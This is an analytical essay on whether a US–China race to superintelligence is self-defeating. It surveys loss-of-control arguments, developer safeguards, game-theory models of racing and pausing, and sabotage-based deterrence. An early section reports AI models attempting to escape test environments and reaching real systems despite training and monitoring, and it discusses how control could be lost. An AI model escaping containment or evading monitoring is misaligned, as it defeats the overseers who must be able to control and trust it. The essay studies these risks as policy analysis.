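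Aguirre notes that ChatGPT refuses to help design a poison even when the person asking works at OpenAI. An AGI aligned with humanity as a whole might similarly refuse to help the United States dominate China, which would disappoint a government that wanted to win a race. To get the advantage Kuiken wanted, the US government would need a system that obeyed it. That is a narrower aim than alignment with humanity, and it requires the kind of control that Aguirre thinks people would lose.

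### The pressure to hand over control

In his third argument, Aguirre expects competition to push people into giving AI more authority than they would like. A commander whose enemy uses AI to make decisions in seconds cannot spend an hour on each one, and a chief executive whose AI adviser is nearly always right will eventually click "yes, go ahead". AI systems might also spread beyond their developers' control.

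*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how an organisation could keep the authority to switch a system off but have no acceptable way to carry on essential services without it. If an AI handled all of a hospital's prescriptions and staffing, nobody would dare to switch it off.

OpenAI's pauses are a poor test of whether a company could withdraw a model that a billion people or an army have come to rely on. OpenAI showed that it could stop training a new model, which is much easier, and ChatGPT kept working throughout.

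The argument is plausible, but it concerns how people choose to use AI. Laws could require hospitals to keep a working backup, and two armies could agree to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The pressure is much stronger in a race, so Aguirre's third argument is a good reason not to race, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could ever control a superintelligence.

### The case that alignment is achievable

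Leading developers, including Amodei, acknowledge the danger but expect to keep control. OpenAI calls alignment a challenge for the whole field and responds by combining three imperfect safeguards: alignment training makes bad behaviour less likely, monitoring catches much of what remains, and security limits the damage. It expects that AI models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models, so that the safeguards improve as fast as the systems they guard.

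This is more encouraging than it may sound, because people would need safeguards that scale with ability if they could no longer keep up with AI. Developers also learn from each accident. OpenAI found the September incident less serious than the earlier ones, and its new monitoring had worked. In the summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found only three in which its models had escaped the test environment and reached real systems.

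The same reports also show that OpenAI's model tried to escape even though its training already penalised such attempts. The company's safety case, an argument from evidence that the system was safe enough, wrongly assumed that the model "could not access the live internet". Tegmark had asked developers for an actual plan, and the safety case was one, but it failed because of an ordinary gap in a network. In Anthropic's three cases, two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A rate of one in 47,000 is low enough for most purposes, but developers run their models an enormous number of times, and a superintelligence might need to escape only once.

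The results of 2026 show that current alignment methods often work but sometimes fail, and that unexpected behavior is part of how developers learn which methods work. They do not show that alignment will fail, because none of these models was a superintelligence and people regained control every time.

### Whether losing control would ruin the winner

Someone could agree that AGI would escape human control and still doubt that this would be a disaster. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that even a misaligned AGI would probably not subjugate or wipe out humanity. Powerful agents often do better by cooperating or avoiding each other, as many animals do, than by fighting.

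The comparison works best when each side can hurt the other. Wolves avoid fighting other wolves because they might get injured, but people had no such reason to hold back with the dodo. Early AGI would need people to run power stations and chip factories, so it would have reason to cooperate with them for a time. A superintelligence with its own robots to do that work would not have that reason, and its behaviour would depend on its goals.

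Tegmark's argument does not depend on human extinction, since few governments would welcome even a peaceful transfer of power to a machine. A friendly superintelligence that ended disease but ignored the president might be wonderful for Americans, but it would be strange for a president to build one deliberately. The claim that "both sides lose massively" is therefore true of the two governments in more cases than of their citizens. Still, a government that put its citizens first might accept a gamble that one concerned about its own power would refuse.

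### Impossible, unsolved or unlikely in a hurry

Some researchers do say that control is impossible. Yampolskiy (2020) collected arguments from several fields that people can never fully control advanced AI. But people do not fully control cars or nuclear reactors either, and they accept a small risk. In *The control problem*, a LessWrong debate about whether control is unsolved or unsolvable, one commenter favoured an ecological argument that because computers do not eat or breathe, their physical needs might in the long run matter more than the goals people gave them. That would be a reason to worry about the distant future, but it is far from a proof that control is impossible.

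Aguirre calls meaningful control "essentially unattainable", but he accepts that a path might exist through formally verified systems, whose makers have proved mathematically that they behave as specified. Developers would have to increase these systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care, which he says would almost completely reverse current priorities. He also writes that complete obedience is "conceivable" but that nobody knows how to achieve it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* similarly leaves open whether a system capable of resisting correction could be made to accept it. These statements support the claim that control is unsolved, but not the stronger claim that it is impossible.

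If superintelligence were impossible to control, the suicide-race argument would still hold almost entirely. Building it would be a mistake for any country at any speed, and a ten-year safety lead would help no more than a ten-day one. The only remaining objection would be that an uncontrolled system might turn out to be benign.

If control is merely unsolved, the argument becomes a strong case for not building superintelligence yet. It does not show that the winner of a race would certainly lose control, so a government that feared China enough might still take the risk.

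The third claim, that developers are unlikely to solve the problem under time pressure, is more a matter of judgement. Nobody has measured the odds, and OpenAI's pauses show that companies can still slow down while competing. But OpenAI also changed its rules with rivals in mind and found gaps in its monitoring only after a serious incident. It then needed weeks of costly work to repair its defences against models much weaker than a superintelligence. It is reasonable to expect a crash programme to do worse than a patient one, which might also fail.

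This third claim supports a stronger argument against the commission's proposal than against AGI itself. A race would use up the time that developers most need, and might keep them from solving soon enough a problem they could otherwise have solved. The claim also gives some support to those who want America to stay ahead, since a long lead could provide that time if the leader spent it on safety.

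## When stopping is in a country's own interest: the race as a game

A government could accept that racing makes AGI more dangerous and still race because it fears its rival won't stop. Whether the risk is enough reason not to race therefore depends on what each country expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, can show how bad the risk must be before stopping serves a country's own interest, but the actual risk has to be estimated by other means.

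### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

An outcome of a game is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for both players. Two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, devised an example in 1950 called the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two suspects separately, and each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So they betray each other and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

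The payoffs used earlier for a risky race to AGI can produce this dilemma. A winner who keeps control of AGI gains 10 and the loser loses 10, but both lose 100 if the AGI escapes. Suppose the risk of escape is 5%, a country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives each country's average payoff, with the American payoff first.

| Risk of 5% | China holds back | China races |
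|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −14.5, +4.5 |
| US races | +4.5, −14.5 | −5, −5 |

If China holds back, the United States gains 4.5 by racing and nothing by holding back. If China races, the United States loses 5 by racing too and 14.5 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. So both countries race and lose 5, although both would have preferred the zero they would get if neither raced.

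At a risk of 30%, the game changes.

| Risk of 30% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −37, −23 |
| US races | −23, −37 | −30, −30 |

As the earlier example showed, racing is a country's better choice only if its rival also races. The game now has two equilibria, in which both countries hold back or both race, and each country races only if it fears that the other will. This is called a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma.

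With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the risk of catastrophe reaches one in eleven. In general, the threshold is w/(w + d), where w is the value of winning and d is the harm from catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, uses a similar model to answer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash would be right about a government that thought winning was as good as catastrophe was bad. That is an odd view for a government, but a commenter on the post suggested that a leader might come close to it if they expected superintelligence to cure ageing and so put an enormous value on getting it soon.

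The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, even though people usually justify racing by the fear of losing. A worse loss does raise the amount of trust a country needs to hold back. At a risk of 30%, the United States should hold back if it sees at least a 23% chance that China will do the same. That minimum rises to 31% if the loss from losing the race is 20 instead of 10. With the original payoffs and a risk of 10%, the minimum is 90%, so a trust dilemma can be almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma.

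### The model by Roussel and colleagues

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven authors, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are at the Future of Life Institute. The paper responds to critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which had warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

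In the model, two countries each choose once whether to race or pause. Five quantities determine which choice is better:

- Δ is the lead, which combines such things as computing power, research progress and GDP. At zero the countries are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
- C is the cost of catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
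- σ is uncertainty. The higher it is, the less the lead decides who wins.
- s is the safety level, meaning the chance that the winner keeps control. Pausing gives 1 and racing gives 0.85, so a winner that raced has a 15% risk of catastrophe.

If W is 1, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If C is 2, a government thinks going from a safe loss to a catastrophe is twice as bad as going from a safe win to a safe loss. If C is 0, it thinks a catastrophe is no worse than a Chinese victory.

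When both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which raises its chance from P to P/(P + (1 − P)e^−B). If the two countries are level and σ is 0.1, the boost is 1.5, and racing alone raises a country's chance from 50% to 82%.

This is enough to work out when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose the two countries are level, W is 1 and the rival pauses. By pausing too, a country gets an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If it races instead, it has an 82% chance of finishing first, followed by an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of losing C. Racing is therefore worth about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C passes 1.59. For any lead, the leader should pause if its rival pauses when

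C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × (1 − P) − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

For the laggard, the country that is behind, P replaces 1 − P in both formulas. Its thresholds are higher because it has little chance of winning at a careful pace and so has less to lose by gambling.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both countries to pause. The Trust world is a trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race. Armstrong and colleagues' older model had counterparts only to Safe Harmony and Preemption.

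### A worked example

The table shows the thresholds for three leads when W is 1, σ is 0.1 and s is 0.85. Roussel and colleagues present their results as charts, so these numbers, like the others in this example, were calculated from their formulas. The last column gives the result if both countries put the cost of catastrophe at 2.

| Lead | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Leader pauses if rival pauses | Leader pauses even if rival races | Laggard pauses if rival pauses | Laggard pauses even if rival races | Result when C = 2 |
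|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Trust |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.4 | Preemption |
| 0.2 | 88% | any cost | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.4 | Subversion |

Two evenly matched countries are in a trust dilemma. Each gets 0.50 if both pause and 0.125 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.45, slightly less than if it had paused too, and the country that pauses gets −0.06. If the harm from catastrophe were 1 instead of 2, racing alone would be worth 0.57 and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

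With a lead of 0.1, both countries race. The leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the lead is too small for the leader to pause alone. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is far enough ahead to do so. Pausing still leaves it a 62% chance of finishing first and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%.

So a small lead can be worse than none. Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption is dominant when the countries are nearly level, but in this example their formulas do not quite support this. Preemption lasts up to a cost of 1.59 when the countries are level, and up to about 3.1, its maximum, when the lead is roughly 0.13. A country that is slightly behind has the strongest reason to gamble, and the leader is not yet far enough ahead to ignore it.

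The model doesn't convert months into Δ, so we can't tell whether the American lead of four to eight months corresponds to 0.1 or 0.2. The important quantity is the size of the lead relative to σ, which nobody has measured either.

Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the thresholds for level countries from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16. The effect of W fits the earlier worry about politicians who describe the race as winner-takes-all.

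### If the race is much more dangerous

Tegmark thinks the risk is far higher than 15%. If s is 0.15, a country that races and wins faces an 85% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries, with the other values as before, a mutual pause is then stable whatever the value of C. But pausing alone is in a country's interest only if C is above about 430, which means its government would have to consider catastrophe hundreds of times as bad as winning is good.

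An 85% risk makes it harder to justify stopping because a country that pauses alone barely reduces the danger. It has only about one chance in 5,000 of finishing first, so its rival's race still carries almost all of the risk, which falls from 85% to about 84.98%. Racing would have kept a 7.5% chance of a safe win, which a desperate government might prefer.

However, the figure of 430 depends heavily on the model's questionable assumption that a country automatically goes faster when it takes more risk. Because the boost B is (1 − s)/σ, raising the risk to 85% also raises the boost from 1.5 to 8.5. If the boost stays at 1.5 instead, a lone pauser keeps its 18% chance of winning safely, and pausing alone is worthwhile at any cost. Some precautions do slow developers down, but failing to monitor a training run, for example, does not make it far more likely to succeed, and there is no reason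 to think that speed rises with risk in the way the model assumes.

In this calculation, greater danger makes it easier to keep an agreement under which both countries stop. It is a good reason for one country to stop alone only if doing so makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely. A very dangerous race is therefore a stronger reason to agree to stop than to stop alone, unless the country that stops alone has some other way to reduce the danger.

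### Weaknesses of the model

The largest problem is that a "pause" in the model still produces a winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a temporary halt, but two paused countries keep competing, and one ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. This is closer to slow and careful development than to a moratorium. A perfectly safe superintelligence is also a surprising outcome in a paper co-written by Aguirre, who doubts that anyone could control one.

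The assumption also makes stopping alone look too attractive, because it lets the paused country still overtake its rival. If the paused country could not overtake, stopping would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and in the example where the countries are level, it would do better to race however bad a catastrophe would be.

The 15% risk is another weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. There is no obvious way to turn that share of researchers into a 15% probability. With the 5% median from the 2023 survey instead, the thresholds for level countries become 2.93 and 5.16. A cost of 2 then puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, which the paper argues they may be able to avoid.

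The paper describes σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in its model the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. A higher σ only means that who wins depends more on chance.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The game has only two countries, each moves once, and both know how large the lead is. It also leaves out domestic politics, so an American president facing an election in two years has the same incentives as the Chinese Communist Party.

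### RAND's model

RAND returned to its own dilemma in 2025. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two equal countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them gets AGI first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra risk. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with a probability of x, which is less than a half. The result is a prisoner's dilemma when

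c < (0.5 − x) × G,

where G is how much better it is to finish first than second. If the cost is higher than that, the countries are in a trust dilemma. For example, if G is 8 and a cautious country has a 25% chance against a reckless one, the dividing line is a cost of 2.

Abraham and colleagues therefore agree with Roussel and colleagues that a high enough cost makes mutual restraint stable. They disagree about whether stopping alone can be in a country's interest. In RAND's model it never is, however large the risk, because one accelerating country is enough to impose the full cost, c, on both. A country that stops alone still bears that cost and also reduces its own chance of finishing first.

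This assumption is harsh, but it fits a real moratorium better, since a country that has stopped building superintelligence will not usually get it first. Abraham and colleagues concede that two reckless projects might be more dangerous than one, in which case restraint by one country would do some good. They also assume that both countries see the same costs and benefits. If Washington feared a loss of control and Beijing did not, the conclusion that both should cooperate would not hold. Like the "pause" of Roussel and colleagues, their baseline is not a moratorium, because somebody always gets AGI in their baseline.

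In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, so what they gain in the meantime also matters. They can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if the other breaks it, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and that going slowly together leaves them better off in the meantime than racing together. The second condition could fail because racing, though expensive, also gives companies better products to sell. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

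### If the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion than RAND because he considers countries that are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI, rather than countries deciding whether to race at all. Tan argues that if a catastrophe would hit both countries whichever of them caused it, its size doesn't affect the decision.

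In the 30% table, for example, if China races, the United States loses 30 by racing and 37 by holding back. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the losses would be 300 and 307, and racing would still be better by 7. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tegmark used almost the same phrase to argue that a rational country would not race.

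The cancellation is correct when China is certain to race and the risk is the same whoever wins. Neither condition is safe to assume. One country's project might be more careful than the other's and so less likely to lose control, and a contest between two projects might be more dangerous than either alone. There is also little sign so far that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. Still, Tan's argument is a good answer to anyone who hopes that frightening enough news will stop a race by itself. Such news will stop a race only if each country believes it has also changed the other's plans.

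Tan suggests two ways out. Developers could face a large penalty for unsafe deployment, or the winner could promise to share the prize. Sharing the prize seems more practical between superpowers, since no court could make either of them pay damages. It would also lower W in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result with fewer steps. It assumes that countries value relative capability over absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. A country that pauses alone then loses security almost by definition. Tegmark disputes that assumption, though it may fairly describe how some governments think. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing also makes the opponent more likely to race, an effect that cannot be captured by a game in which both countries choose once, simultaneously.

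### Watching and responding

Governments and companies watch each other and can change speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this for two AI companies and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed, g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits.

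If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is in a middle range, there is one equilibrium in which they race and another in which they pace themselves, slowing down so that safety research can keep up. If it is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not.

The middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α. The speed of safety research, as a fraction of the companies' top speed, is g. α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 1. If g rises to 0.9, the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.2. A much smaller risk is then enough to make pacing stable, because companies that wait for safety research give up less growth. Funding more safety research could therefore help slow a race as well as make it safer.

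The high-risk case gives Tegmark some support, because a leader can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The danger comes from the most advanced AI, so the leader can reduce it alone until the rival catches up. A country that is several months ahead might be in this position. But if AI is already far ahead of safety research, waiting for safety to catch up takes too long, and the leader prefers to keep racing.

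Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives any delay in response when the risk is high enough, but may collapse when the risk is in the middle range. The leading companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell, so this is a practical problem.

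People may not respond to risk as neatly as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of volunteers run an imaginary AI race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also made the player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

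Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose unsafe development. They responded more to each other. Players were more likely to take risks after an opponent had, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those in front. This resembles the Subversion world, in which the laggard races. These results cast some doubt on the idea that countries will hold back once they see how great the danger is. But the findings about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A government facing a disaster that would also kill its own population might be more careful.

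### Whether the danger looks greater than it did

In practice, a government acts on how much harm it thinks a catastrophe would do. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising. They point to the 2023 statements by researchers, opinion polls, Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety and the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks. They also cite the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up.

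Nearly all of this evidence is Western, except for the summits, where China signed the Bletchley declaration. It is also old. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and has since rejected international control of AI. The *Qiushi* article of November 2026, which warned that AI could threaten human survival, is more useful evidence for their argument, because a trust dilemma requires both countries to see the danger.

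The best-known American poll on superintelligence is the institute's own. For the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), pollsters gave 2,000 adults short descriptions of the technology and asked what should happen to it. The institute reported that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI either for ever or until somebody had proved it safe and controllable. That total combines 30% who said never and 34% who wanted proof first, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

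A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Roussel and colleagues say this corroborates the 64%, but it does not, because the poll dates from May 2023 and asked a different question. Believing that AI is a threat is a reason to want a moratorium, but it is not the same as wanting one.

Tegmark went further than the institute's poll supports when he said in a Future of Life Institute statement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The poll found that 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Many of the others wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and some of them may still want America to reach superintelligence first. In the institute's full results, a majority also expected somebody to build superhuman AI eventually.

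Polls by other organisations show similar worry but less support for a ban. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% hold that view. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half or slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

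Most of these questions leave out the rival, so they miss the problem that the games describe. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) is more helpful. Most of the American voters in its April survey preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead in AI to China. Stricter rules are much milder than a moratorium, and the question did not mention a Chinese superintelligence, but most voters still accepted a risk that nobody playing a prisoner's dilemma would accept. Trump, by contrast, opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI.

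## Whether a national AGI project would invite sabotage or war

In the games described above, each country could only race or hold back. A country that fears losing can also try to stop the other side by hacking its project, sabotaging its equipment or bombing its data centres. The risk of such an attack would be an objection to an AGI Manhattan Project even if the United States were certain to control what it built, because China would have good reason to fear an AGI that obeyed an American president.

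### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman made this objection in *The Manhattan Trap*, a month after the commission's report. They argue that if two assumptions needed to justify a race to superintelligence are both true, racing is extremely dangerous.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in the owner's military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. The other assumption is that governments put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. If China did not understand this, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no one to race against.

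Kuiken's warning of a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" is close to the first assumption. But the argument does not apply to people who want AI for economic growth and expect its benefits to spread gradually. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

A government that put survival first would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and would have to act before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think that China or Russia might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States would keep the war limited to avoid a nuclear exchange. American advocates of a lead in AI have given both countries cause for alarm. Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year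 the Soviet Union collapsed.

According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence was, but then there would be no race to win.
- The project might stay secret, which they think is unlikely at the scale required.
- China might be confident enough of winning that it preferred not to attack. That would mean a very close race, so the United States would not have the long lead that is supposed to leave time for safety.

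The Chinese government may well be slow to see what superintelligence could do, and they dismiss this possibility too quickly. An American strategist might want to finish building it before China caught on. But a crash programme that Congress had publicly compared to the atomic bomb would probably draw China's attention.

If the project survived all this, its makers could still lose control of the system they built, which would be powerful enough to defeat the American military as well as its rivals. Katzke and Futerman do not say how likely this is, but they argue that it is more likely if AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, as the case for racing assumes. A single system would probably have to improve very rapidly to outpace all its rivals, and rapid improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control. Supporters of racing therefore cannot easily expect both a sudden,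 overwhelming lead and ample time for safety work.

Finally, the United States might win the race and keep control of the system but still lose its democracy. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. Today, a president who wants to seize power needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles ahead of its operators' instructions, but doubt that anyone could work out how to ensure this quickly and in secret. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after he became president.

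This objection deserves more attention than it gets, because people usually justify the race as a defence of democracy. It does not mean an American victory would be as bad as a Chinese one. An American project would at least begin under courts, elections and a free press, and Congress could write limits into the contracts, though the commission proposed none.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example that seems to favour racing, but it leaves out the risk of war. An American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. If a major war would be just as disastrous, and building superintelligence carries more than about an 11% chance of starting one, the total risk of disaster passes 20% and holding back becomes the better choice.

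### Deterrence by sabotage

Three months later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using this danger as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They oppose an AGI Manhattan Project because it assumes that rivals would accept American dominance or a risk of annihilation without trying to prevent either. They call their alternative "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

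Under MAIM, each power watches its rival's AI projects and threatens to disable any that might produce superintelligence first. A power carrying out that threat would start with covert sabotage and, if necessary, move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs design their successors without human help. Short of that, competition would continue. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own chips and drones, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

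The Future of Life Institute could accept much of this. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that a race would end in loss of control and that a national crash programme would provoke China. They thank Tegmark and Katzke in their acknowledgements, though this does not mean either endorses the plan.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with the institute about what would restrain the two countries. Tegmark expects each government to ban uncontrollable AGI at home to protect its own power. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because a country could break it, and want each side to remain able to wreck the other's project. If China were determined to build AGI, a case Akash raised with Tegmark on LessWrong, their answer would be to sabotage its project.

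The two sides also want different things from the delay. The institute wants superintelligence prohibited until there is public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope that MAIM will hold off dangerous projects for some years, until countries can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

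MIRI, a research institute in California, has long argued for halting the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, writing for himself and not the whole institute, doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch a training run closely, and if someone corrupts it they can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, but even missile strikes have never halted AI development. He admits that this is a small sample.

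In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published within days of the proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. They argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country that refused to stop. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Its data centres would be too large and too hot to bury easily, and a powerful rival could block its supply of chips for months or years.

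Abecassis is probably right that sabotage would only cause delay, but a delay might be all China needs. If China is four to eight months behind, an attack that delayed the Americans by six months would wipe out most or all of their lead. Sabotage would be much less useful for preventing superintelligence altogether, since both countries could rebuild.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that if AGI projects could resist hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should avoid the strictest level of cybersecurity and build data centres far from other important infrastructure, so that a rival could attack them with less loss of life. This makes sense as a way to prevent war, but weaker cybersecurity would also make theft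 easier, and it is hard to imagine Congress funding a crash programme and then leaving it open to Chinese hackers.

### Whether anyone could see the red line

A country under nuclear attack can usually see the missiles coming and tell who fired them. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development gives no such clear signal, because the United States could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. MIRI's essay also points out that a state may not know when to carry out a threat of sabotage without inspections, yet Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use that threat to obtain inspections.

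Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to react. In their view, it matters little who carried out an attack, because MAIM works by stopping a project rather than punishing an aggressor.

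The comparison with the power grid is not very reassuring, because it would be much harder to tell when AI research had become fully autonomous than to notice a blackout. The Chinese companies that are automating their own research presumably think they are developing products, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. A foreign intelligence agency would have to decide whether a company was developing products or pursuing dominance.

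Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which other countries could monitor more easily. This would also delay some useful AI, because it depends on the same chips and data centres.

### Whether a nuclear power would go to war over data centres

States have bombed nuclear programmes to keep rivals from getting the bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which neither Iraq nor Iran had. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it.

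Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer a chance of American domination to a chance of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by threatening massive retaliation and making its data centres harder to attack. Wildeford and Delaney do not think this policy is obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM.

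Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument, starting with a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months, through anything from hacking to missile strikes, and then a 60% chance that America would back down. Multiplying the three gives Delaney's estimate of about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what would happen.

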